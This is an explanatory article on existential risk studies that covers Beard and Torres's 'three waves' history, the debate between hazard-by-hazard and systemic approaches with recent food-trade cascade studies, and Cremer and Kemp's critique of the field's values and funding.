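# The "third wave" of existential risk studies

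## How existential risk studies came to be divided into three waves

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on broader definitions, of an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Existential risk studies is the academic field concerned with how this might happen and how to prevent it. The related term global catastrophic risk covers very severe harm worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction, and many researchers work on both.

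Much of the field developed around two university centres. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 to study extinction-level threats from present and future technology. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard wrote that the field was at a crossroads and needed to reflect on how it defines itself.

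The idea that the field has a "third wave" comes from two of its members, Beard, who works at the Cambridge centre, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They set it out in a short history, Beard and Torres (2020), *Ripples on the great sea of life*, and republished it as a chapter of a 2024 anthology of the same name. Gideon Futerman, who wants the field to move further in the direction they describe, divides it differently. In a talk he posted online as Deogin (2022), *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, he contrasted a "simple" paradigm with a "complex" one. The 2023 *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which Futerman drafted and Beard signed, does not mention a third wave either. Ben West also used the term "third wave" in 2023, but for a possible new period in the history of the effective altruism movement, with less money and with AI safety going mainstream.

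Beard and Torres use "wave" and "paradigm" interchangeably. They take "paradigm" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and use it to mean a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their key terms, which values motivate them, how they classify risks, and what methods they use.

### The first wave: securing a posthuman future

People thought about human extinction long before the field existed. Novelists wrote about it in the early nineteenth century, and after 1945 scientists warned the public about nuclear war, pesticides and, later, nuclear winter. Beard and Torres date the field itself to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), because it treated all such dangers as a single kind of risk.

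Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most earlier writers had worried about mass death and the end of the species, but on Bostrom's definition an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive if it closed off what humanity might otherwise have become.

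What humanity might become depends on what one values, and Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's answer to transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, for example by greatly extending intelligence and healthy life, perhaps until they count as "posthuman". Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain, so adding happy people to the world is good in itself. Together, these views make the stakes enormous. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ biological people per century, or 10³⁸ if people could live as computer simulations. Many philosophers, including some utilitarians, deny that adding happy people is good in itself. Jan Narveson argued that utilitarians "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

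The same values run through Bostrom's classification, which goes by outcome:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
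- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

Bangs are the only category that makes sense without the idea of posthumanity. A peaceful society that lasts a million years without enhancing anyone would count as a crunch, and therefore an existential catastrophe, if it had permanently lost the ability to enhance people. A reader with no transhumanist sympathies would struggle to see why.

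The first wave's methods were less novel. Beard and Torres say it largely inherited the approach they call "etiological" from the worried scientists. In this hazard-first approach, researchers separate risks by their main cause, trace a chain from that cause to disaster, and look for a link to break. Nuclear war, for example, leads to firestorms, then to soot in the stratosphere, then to famine. Bostrom went through possible bangs one at a time in rough order of probability, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He left out supervolcanoes and loss of biodiversity because he considered them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

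The more distinctive method was anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own place in history. Its best-known product is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. If 100 billion people have lived so far, they make up half of all humans if the final total is 200 billion, but only one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Someone who reasons as if they were a random draw from all humans who will ever live should consider their early position 500 times more probable if the total is 200 billion, and should raise their estimate of early extinction accordingly. Beard and Torres note that scholars in the field widely accept such arguments, while outsiders are mostly sceptical. Their larger criticism of this wave is that few people share its goals, which narrowed its research to a handful of technological risks and made it hard to cooperate with others.

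### The second wave: doing the most good

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape after 2009 and at first concentrated on global poverty. Some members then reasoned that if everyone's welfare counts equally, and most people who will ever live have not been born yet, the best way to help people is to improve the long-term future. This view, called longtermism, does not require transhumanism or, strictly speaking, utilitarianism, since people who value art, science or friendship can also want a longer future that holds more of them. Beard and Torres nonetheless observe that most effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism. They also judged, when they wrote, that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists. Money from the movement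 helped to found new centres and supported existing ones.

Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is (how much difference extra work would make). These criteria can favour a risk that is not the most probable one. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists put the control of superintelligent AI first because so few people were working on it and more work looked useful, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely cause of catastrophe.

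Behind the test stands expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The rule is to choose the action for which this average is highest. In a 2013 article on preventing existential risk, Bostrom took 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative estimate of what a catastrophe would destroy, leaving out space colonisation and minds in software. (A billion people at a time, each living a century, add up to that number over a billion years.) Now suppose a project cuts the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, and

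10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

So a change in risk too small to measure has the same expected value as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom also made the argument with larger numbers. He started from 10⁵⁴ possible years of life, allowed only a 1% chance that this figure is right, and concluded that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. His inputs actually yield about 10³⁰ century-long lives, ten orders of magnitude more than he claimed, but both numbers are so large that the argument's conclusion is the same.

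The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. They assume that averting a catastrophe now secures all 10¹⁶ lives, which is true only if humanity also survives every later danger. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in ten per century, humanity could expect about ten more centuries instead of ten million. At the same population, that is 10¹⁰ lives, and the project above would be worth roughly a hundred lives. That is still good value for a cheap project, but it no longer outweighs every other cause.

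Others distrust the rule of maximizing expected value. In the thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging", a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that the rule requires obeying them even if they are very unlikely to be telling the truth. This suggests that the rule may be flawed.

Reliance on expected value also led to a new definition of existential risk. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining it as an event "which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a totalitarian state conquers the world, looks likely to last forever, and then falls after a few centuries. This is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity's potential survived, but it is under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, because the prospects for the future fell at the moment of conquest. They called the opposite case, a large gain in expected value,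 "existential hope".

The second wave has no classification of its own comparable to "bangs" and "whimpers". Its closest equivalent is a distinction between "targeted" work on particular risks and "broad" work such as improving education or political institutions. Beard and Torres point to Bayesian probability as a source of the wave's methods. The Bayesian approach treats probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, and it encouraged researchers to survey experts, build very simple models, and publish their own best guesses.

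### The third wave: systems and many values

As the field grew, it drew in people from the earth and life sciences, disaster studies and public policy, and Beard and Torres see a third wave in the work that followed. Its members reject the hazard-first approach. They study how dangers arise within connected systems, and give as much attention to why societies are vulnerable as to the hazards themselves. They hold various ethical views, and a growing number do not accept, or actively oppose, the idea that one should maximise future value. As agreement on values has weakened, definitions have become less precise. Many are content to speak of "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse", or fall back on global catastrophic risk. They classify the parts of a catastrophe, such as the critical system that fails and the way the failure spreads, whereas Bostrom classified its outcomes.

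### Does the account hold up?

Beard and Torres present the three waves as a useful story, and hope it will show that apparently contradictory work is complementary. They say that the waves are not cohesive groups or schools of thought, that many scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind, and that later waves have not replaced earlier ones. By the end of the chapter, though, they describe the field as having two dominant paradigms, longtermism and the systems view, which are "in many ways incompatible". This is hard to reconcile with the hope that the work is complementary, at least where the two paradigms compete for the same funding or attention.

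The dates overlap more than the word "wave" suggests. Beard and Torres's early example of third-wave thinking, a 2014 paper by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh on planetary boundaries, appeared a year before Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second-wave definition. Systems modelling goes back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome, which Beard and Torres place in the field's prehistory. The contributors overlap too, since Cotton-Barratt also appears in the third-wave section as co-author of a scheme for classifying ways to prevent extinction.

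Bostrom is harder to classify. In 2019 he argued that the world is vulnerable because it has little capacity for preventive policing or global governance and contains actors with very diverse motives. Under those conditions, some new technology might make mass destruction too easy or too tempting. Beard and Torres include this among third-wave classifications, but concede that Bostrom keeps the hazard-centred perspective of the earlier waves and names each type of vulnerability after an imagined technology, such as "very easy nukes". His attention to institutions and motives fits the third wave, but his method does not. Beard and Torres give no rule for deciding which of their four criteria should take priority when they conflict.

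Beard and Torres, who wrote this history, say openly that they belong "squarely" in the third wave, and Torres has since published an essay against longtermism. This doesn't make the history wrong, but it may have affected its balance. Their accounts of the transhumanist and effective altruist waves each end with the limitations of that approach, while their account of the third ends with two lessons that the rest of the field should learn from it.

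Beard also gives a different account in the afterword to a collection from the Cambridge centre. Beard (2023), *Afterword*, lists Bayesian reasoning, utilitarianism and transhumanism among the shared assumptions of the first wave. It describes the second wave as a period of rapid expansion in the 2010s, with new centres, committed funders and "a far weaker set of assumptions", and does not mention effective altruism. The afterword seems closer to the evidence on Bayesian reasoning, since Bostrom was already defining the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate" in 2002. The earlier chapter allows for this to some extent, saying that the methods had a long history and only became prominent later. The two accounts differ more fundamentally on the second wave, which the chapter presents as a paradigm with its own ethics and decision theory and the afterword presents mostly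 as a stage of growth. Beard adds that this view of the history is "by no means universally shared".

A more hostile reading would treat the first two waves as one. In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". According to Gleiberman, transhumanists were known by the late 1990s for libertarian politics and boundless optimism about technology. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others that they would win more support by stressing safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that they recast their programme as humanitarian, first as saving lives and then as preventing existential risk, and that effective altruism later continued it under the name of longtermism. As evidence, Gleiberman compares the aims of transhumanists in the 1980s and 1990s with the projects that the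 FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, invited in 2022, and finds them strikingly alike.

The continuity of people and projects is real. Beard and Torres say that the vast majority of first-wave researchers embraced effective altruism, and Bostrom's institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The claim about strategy is harder to establish. Hughes's advice shows what one transhumanist wanted in 2002, before effective altruism existed, and a shared list of projects doesn't explain why later people adopted it. The longtermist argument also doesn't depend on transhumanist premises. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes ordinary people with normal lifespans on Earth, so someone who found the posthuman future repellent could still accept the calculation.

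Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp also combine the first two waves in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, which groups transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism into a single "techno-utopian approach". Like Futerman's scheme, this leaves two camps, but Cremer and Kemp divide the field mainly by its values, while Futerman divides it mainly by its methods. Settling the argument about values would not settle the one about methods, because a longtermist can study failures that spread through connected systems, and someone who cares only about people alive today can study a single hazard, such as asteroids, in isolation.

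## Studying risks one at a time or as a connected system

Researchers disagree about whether to start with the things that might kill people or with the systems people depend on to stay alive. In the talk he posted as Deogin, Futerman describes a "simple" paradigm that combines the first approach with effective altruism's tests for choosing causes, and relies heavily on forecasts and toy models. One of his examples is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which Toby Ord gives each hazard its own probability of causing an existential catastrophe. Researchers in the "complex" paradigm expect danger to come mostly from fragile connections between food, finance, trade, climate and government, and doubt that anyone can predict the path it will take. Futerman thinks effective altruists neglect the complex paradigm. He thinks the simple one leaves out too much, though he doesn't think it is wrong.

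### What a hazard needs in order to do damage

The complex paradigm takes much of its vocabulary from disaster research. Futerman explains three of the terms with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. A fourth term, response, covers what people do about the danger, and their actions can make things worse. In a 2024 introduction to disaster research for effective altruists, Cooke gives the example of someone who tries to cut a bullet out of a gunshot victim and does more harm.

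Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write the relationship as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Cooke warns against plugging numbers into formulas of this kind. But the multiplication does illustrate that reducing any of the three factors reduces the risk. A country can't prevent an earthquake, but it can build stronger houses or build them somewhere else.

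Liu and colleagues use the term "boring apocalypses" for slow, complicated routes to disaster in which no single event is dramatic enough to look like the cause. They sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted (they cite the lack of an asteroid defence programme) or because people acted carelessly, as when farmers across the world come to rely on the same few strains of staple crops. A few are deliberate, such as the United States' policy of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which strengthens deterrence but raises the chance of an accidental war.

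They also concede that some hazards are so extreme that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. If a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable, good institutions and food reserves wouldn't help. The systemic approach is therefore most useful for hazards that people could survive with better preparation.

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2018) offers a more practical scheme. It breaks each catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. After a large asteroid strike, for example, the food system fails, a dust cloud spreads the damage by blocking sunlight, and the failure to prevent it is the lack of technology to deflect the asteroid.

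Avin and colleagues set out eight scenarios in a table of critical systems and spread mechanisms. Asteroid strikes, super-eruptions and nuclear war have different causes, but all three could block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. A way of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them, and someone who judged it only as a defence against asteroids would undervalue it. They don't conclude that such a measure should come first, since that also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of the scenarios. They also leave the third part of their scheme out of the table, because it splits every scenario into many. For instance, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident calls for different policies from one that starts with poor veterinary monitoring.

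Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, argues that researchers overlook slow, interconnected dangers because of complexity, cognitive biases and a failure of imagination. In Cooke's summary, "sexy" risks such as asteroid strikes and hostile AI fit into existing disciplines, arrive suddenly, and have technology as their cause or cure. "Unsexy" risks cross disciplines, build up gradually and come from ordinary human behaviour, so people get used to them. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation. The typology may explain why people neglect a danger, but a neglected danger can still be small. Whether overpopulation could cause a global catastrophe depends on evidence about food, resources and birth rates, which the typology doesn't provide.

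### From "risks" to "risk"

Futerman argues, more radically, that if catastrophes come from combinations, researchers should stop talking about separate "risks" and talk about "risk", to which many things contribute. He imagines a deadly pandemic that can spread only because of global trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famines around the world. Neither the pandemic nor climate change would have caused collapse alone, so neither can be singled out as the existential risk.

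Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives a simple reason why dependence is dangerous. Suppose a system needs all N of its components, and each component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The probability that the system fails is then

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system needs all ten of its components to work, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 9.6% chance of failing. The most efficient farms once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, which many farms could lose at the same time. Backups can reduce this fragility, and Manheim notes that computer networks don't show it because engineers designed them to be resilient.

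*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, applies similar thinking to climate change. As Futerman describes it, food failures, economic damage and water shortages could reinforce one another until whole systems fail together. He contrasts this with Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that one catastrophe is more likely than two or more at once.

Assuming that two risks are independent can understate the chance that both occur. Suppose two shocks each have a 10% chance of happening in some period. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5% (0.1 × 0.5), five times the estimate that assumes independence.

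A double shock would cause extinction only if the two shocks together did far more harm than either alone, the harm reached nearly everywhere people live, and the survivors failed to recover. If that happens in one double shock in a thousand, the extra four percentage points in the probability of a double shock add 0.004 points to the risk of extinction, or one chance in 25,000. If it happens in one in ten, they add 0.4 points, which is four times Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from climate change. Knowing how closely the shocks are linked doesn't help anyone choose between these two rates.

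Futerman found in his research on solar geoengineering that combined shocks are not always worse. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It would probably reduce climate damage, and Futerman and his colleagues were starting to investigate whether it could also keep the climate from passing dangerous tipping points. But if some other disaster stopped it, the planet would warm very quickly, which researchers call "termination shock". Seth Baum calls the whole sequence a "double catastrophe".

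Futerman considered the case where the other disaster is a nuclear war. He found it very unclear that geoengineering would make the outcome worse, and thought the outcome would probably be slightly milder with it. Presumably this is because soot from burning cities cools the Earth, while the end of geoengineering warms it. He described this as work in progress and gave no numbers, but the case shows that researchers need to study each interaction rather than assume it adds to the damage.

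Geoengineering is also a problem for the popular approach of staying within limits known to be safe for the Earth system, because both using it and not using it carry unknown dangers. Futerman, who compares this approach to stopping at the edge of a dark forest, turned instead to exercises in which experts write storylines about how governments might handle various shocks. The storylines may reveal weaknesses nobody had thought of, but because they come without probabilities, they are not much help in deciding which weakness deserves the most money.

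### The case for starting simple

Ord replied to the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and agreed that the field should have both approaches. He defended simple models by arguing that accuracy isn't enough. The truth is as complex as the universe, so people can always argue that a more complex model is closer to it. He thought the extra accuracy should also outweigh the drawbacks. Complex models are harder to use and explain, and they can overfit, meaning that they match the quirks of past data and then predict badly. Simple models give clear insights that other people can check without spending months on the model. Ord recommended starting as simply as possible and adding complexity only where it fixes a glaring fault. Where he saw no such fault, he was happy to wait for the supporters of complex models to point to important results.

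He can still account for indirect effects. His 0.1% estimate for climate change covers only the loss of almost all of humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of climate change causing a deep collapse of civilisation at roughly 1%, expected people to recover in most such cases, and considered climate change more of a "risk factor" than a direct risk. Other commenters noted that government departments and academic fields mostly divide their work by hazard, so research divided the same way reaches them more easily. One warned that talk of complexity becomes unfalsifiable unless its supporters build a model that explains something simpler models can't.

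John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change and existential risk, said in 2022 that published climate-economy models imply losses of about 1–5% of GDP relative to a world without climate change. Economies keep growing in these models, so people still end up richer than they are today. Halstead also denied that he had ignored cascades. His report traced chains such as the one from climate change to civil conflict, political instability and then war between states, and he asked what a systemic approach would add.

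He also argued that Futerman's reasoning proves too much. In ordinary economic analysis, problems like mispriced water, immigration restrictions and housing regulation do at least as much damage as climate change. If cascades from climate change add between 0.01 and 1 percentage point of existential risk, he said, then so should each of these, and doom would be almost certain. That is an overstatement, because the eleven such problems he listed would add only eleven points even at the top of the range. His historical version of the argument is stronger. The world of 1980 was poorer and less able to cope, yet its droughts and floods did not set off a global cascade.

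### Who has to prove what

Futerman answered that climate-economy models work best close to present conditions, so they provide little information about rare and extreme outcomes. Halstead accepted that the models miss some tipping points but, after looking at the research, couldn't see how these tipping points would change the total much.

Futerman also wrote that, with existential risk, a negative statement ("this won't do this") needs more evidence than a certain kind of positive one ("it is plausible that this could happen"). This claim has some merit, because if few people have looked for ways a connected system might break, their failure to find one is weak evidence of safety.

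But the two statements don't really compete, because "it could contribute" is true of almost anything and is compatible with a probability of one in a million. Estimates such as 0.1% and 1% do compete, and the burden is the same in both directions. By Bayes' rule, moving from 1% to 0.1% takes evidence about ten times as likely if the danger is unreal as if it is real, and moving from 0.1% to 1% takes equally strong evidence the other way. The higher burden is easier to defend by appeal to the stakes, since wrongly dismissing an extinction risk does far more harm than wrongly worrying about a harmless one. But high stakes are a reason to act cautiously, not to believe the higher estimate. The appeal to the stakes also helps less when money for one danger comes out of the budget for another.

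Futerman has a stronger reply to the historical argument. A hyper-globalised economy has existed for only a few decades, and if the chance of a global cascade were 5% per century, the world would have had a 98% chance of getting through forty years without one. The lack of a cascade so far is therefore evidence against the claim that the world is extremely fragile, but it is little evidence against the more modest claim, and it can't support that claim either.

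When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman doubted that "existential risk due to X" exists, but guessed that climate change adds somewhere from under 0.01 to 2 percentage points to overall risk. Ord's 0.1% falls within that range. They seem to disagree mainly about how confident anyone can be that the true figure is low.

### What systemic research has found

A commenter in the same discussion answered Ord's request for results by pointing to work by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on how well island nations would withstand a range of catastrophes. New Zealand produces a lot of food, but relies on road transport to distribute it and has closed its only oil refinery. If fuel imports stopped, it might have food that it couldn't deliver. Researchers who studied hazards one at a time could easily miss this problem, which a government can act on. Reopening the refinery may not be the best remedy, since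 it would help only if the country could still get crude oil.

Lara Mani and colleagues looked for "pinch points", places where even a small volcanic eruption could set off failures around the world. Small eruptions are more common than huge ones, so researchers who consider only super-eruptions may be overlooking the more likely danger. This kind of mapping can't show how bad the consequences would be. Futerman points out that when a ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the ripple effects far exceeded the initial damage, but they came nowhere near a global catastrophe.

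Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, offer more numbers. They modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat, using trade flows from 2022. They then tried out two disasters:

- **Loss of sunlight:** India and Pakistan fight a war with 250 nuclear weapons, which puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere.
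- **Loss of infrastructure:** something like a solar storm, a cyberattack or an extreme pandemic stops industry worldwide, and farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

The model cuts each country's exports in proportion to its lost yield, so a country that loses 30% of its wheat yield exports 30% less wheat. Most countries lose 50–100% of their food imports after the war and 25–50% after the loss of infrastructure, even though the median fall in wheat yields is similar in both. The war reduces trade more because yields fall especially sharply in the main exporting countries, while the loss of infrastructure lowers yields more evenly across countries. This analysis is close to what Ord was asking for, since comparing typical harvests would have missed much of the difference between the two disasters.

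The model leaves out price changes and new trading partners, so real losses could be larger or smaller. Losing imports would not necessarily cause famine, because some countries grow most of their own food. The study also relies on hazard-first work, because its yield losses come from separate models of nuclear war and industrial failure.

Fosch, Aleta and colleagues (2026), in *Diversification of global food trade partners increased inequalities*, tested whether growing trade has made food supplies more fragile, using simulations for 12 kinds of food in every year from 1986 to 2022. In each simulation, they wiped out one country's entire production, let countries that ran short cut their own exports, and counted how many ended up short by more than 1% of annual demand. These cascades of shortages grew over the period. For grain, the largest 5% each reached at least 20% of countries in 2022,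 up from at least 4% in the 1980s.

However, grain also became less dependent on a single supplier. In 1986, a production failure in the United States would have affected 30–33% of countries, and one in any other major producer less than 21%, but this gap later closed. Oils and fats became more dependent on single suppliers. As the palm oil industry grew, Indonesia and Malaysia became so central that losing either country's production would affect 50–63% of countries. These figures measure how widely shortages spread rather than how severe they are, and a 1% shortfall is far less serious than starvation.

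Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the real network. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a review, reports that the network reorganised quickly and didn't break apart, but that adapting was extremely expensive. Fosch and colleagues report that acute food insecurity rose from 193 million people to nearly 258 million in a year, which they attribute to the war, drought and the effects of the pandemic. Both sides can cite this episode. A regional war helped cause hunger on other continents, as systemic researchers would expect, but the system did not collapse, and prices began to stabilise in 2023.

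Shocks as large as these models assume are also unusual. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that global falls of more than 5% were rare between 1961 and 2023, although the worst fall in a typical country was about 30%. The 2025 trade study cites a much gloomier forecast of an 80% chance this century of a global yield shock of at least 10%, caused by harvests failing in several major regions at once. The record can't rule this out, because even if such shocks came at that rate, there would be a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none in 63 years.

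### What evidence would separate the two views

Some of the disagreement can be tested. Halstead cites the large fall in deaths from weather disasters as evidence that societies are becoming more resilient, while Fosch and colleagues found that shortages now spread further. Both could be right if wealth saves lives while trade spreads shortages. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how much hunger and death followed shocks of similar size in different decades. They could also build models from data up to 2021 and check them against what happened in 2022. If a network model were no better than a simple ranking by poverty and dependence on imports at predicting which countries suffered, the added complexity would not be justified under Ord's rule.

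Manheim hypothesises that continued technological development will make civilisation so fragile that a shock big enough to destroy it becomes almost certain. He usefully lists the assumptions behind this hypothesis, and says it fails if new technology starts to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if resources become so abundant that robustness is cheap, or if engineers learn to spot weaknesses before they cause failures. People can track these trends. But the first assumption holds if even one critical system keeps getting more fragile, so a more robust grain supply alone can't refute it.

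The two approaches may also suit different dangers. Futerman uses researcher Anders Sandberg's picture of risk as a network with a densely connected core and an edge where hazards have few connections. In this picture, only the complex approach works at the core, while the simple approach works well at the edge. Which approach should take priority then depends on where most of the risk lies. If most of it comes from hazards that would kill everyone however well prepared they were, researchers should concentrate on preventing those hazards. Reducing vulnerability matters more if most of the risk comes from disasters that people would survive unless other systems failed too.

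To decide between these, researchers would need to know how likely a worldwide collapse is to end in extinction. History is little help because past collapses were local, as Halstead points out, and people elsewhere carried on. Estimates for a global collapse have to start from what survivors would still have, such as farmland, seed, tools and fuel, and whether scattered groups could support themselves with it.

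## How plural the field should be and who should steer it

Research on how societies collapse competes for money with research on single hazards, and a few funders decide how much each receives. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential researchers, and apparently some of its main funders, share values that few of the people they hope to protect are likely to hold.

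Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, and holds that people have an overwhelming duty to secure a posthuman future, by exceptional measures if necessary. Few texts contain every element, but Cremer and Kemp find many of the elements in the best-known texts. As evidence that the outlook is rare, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men.

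### How values get into the analysis

The values in Bostrom's definition of existential risk are at least explicit. Cremer and Kemp worry more about later definitions, which refer to the loss of "potential" or "expected value" without saying what has value. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity first to make itself safe from existential risk, and then to hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it consists of.

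They admit that this problem is smaller for some dangers than for others. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so people can worry about asteroids without a theory of human potential. But Ord also counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to separate the study of what could kill everyone from the study of which futures are good. This would clear up at least one confusion, since journalists often report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a chance of extinction, although it also covers futures in which people survive.

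Cremer and Kemp argue that values and guesswork also affect how risks are ranked. Ord prioritizes "direct" risks over "risk factors", and a danger looks direct if someone can tell a complete story in which it kills everyone. Such stories are easiest to tell about technology that doesn't exist yet, because there is little evidence to contradict them. There is far more data on climate change, which limits the stories people can tell about it. This is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show which way the ranking is wrong, because the risk from a new technology is uncertain and could be higher than the estimate.

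### How protection could add to the danger

Cremer and Kemp's most serious criticism is that the techno-utopian approach could make catastrophe more likely. Its supporters expect most of the danger to come from new technology, yet they also count a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, which leaves little room for stopping development. Many of them prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict decades ahead which technologies will be protective and which dangerous, and ask why this approach should be easier than a ban. One of their examples of restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and research seems to have declined after a 1976 treaty prohibited hostile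 uses. This may be an easy case, since states give up a weapon more readily when it promises little advantage.

The other danger is that governments will answer a threat with emergency powers and then keep them, a tendency Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". Under the threat of nuclear war, the United States built a large system of military secrecy and gave one person the authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Governments could use the prospect of extinction to justify stronger measures. Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone who starts to build a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp unfairly treated this as a proposal, since Bostrom was asking what it would take to survive if such weapons became easy to make. Cremer and Kemp point out that he published it in a policy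 journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it to a wide audience.

The nuclear example supports their fear about governments better than their fear about researchers. American leaders took those powers decades before existential risk studies existed, so the threat alone was enough to prompt them. The field could add academic backing for similar measures against threats that are still hypothetical.

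### The democratic alternative

Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with different values and to put its policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, then to a wider group of citizens. They give three reasons. Everyone bears the risk, so everyone should have a say in which risks to take. Diverse groups make better judgements. Finally, voters would guard against extreme plans, because they would be unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a space-faring utopia.

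The second reason is the weakest. It rests partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. But the problem-solvers in that model all agree on what counts as a better solution, and Cremer and Kemp complain that people disagree about this when they think about the future. The model may still apply to factual questions, such as how a pandemic would spread.

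One commenter also objected that the paper never discusses how a democracy could represent future generations, which leaves a gap in the safeguard. Voters have a strong interest in preventing disasters that might kill them, but less interest in preventing disasters that would happen after they die.

### How the field received the paper

In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper and that the published text was version 28. Some senior researchers had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer didn't know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied in public that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and two said they would like to fund more of it.

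These promises make deliberate retaliation less likely, but a researcher whose job depends on one funder may hold back criticism without any threat. One commenter, who thought the paper asserted more than it argued, said funders should be free to stop supporting bad arguments. Where one funder dominates, its staff decide whether a criticism is wrong or only looks wrong from inside the current paradigm, a distinction the commenter admitted is hard to make.

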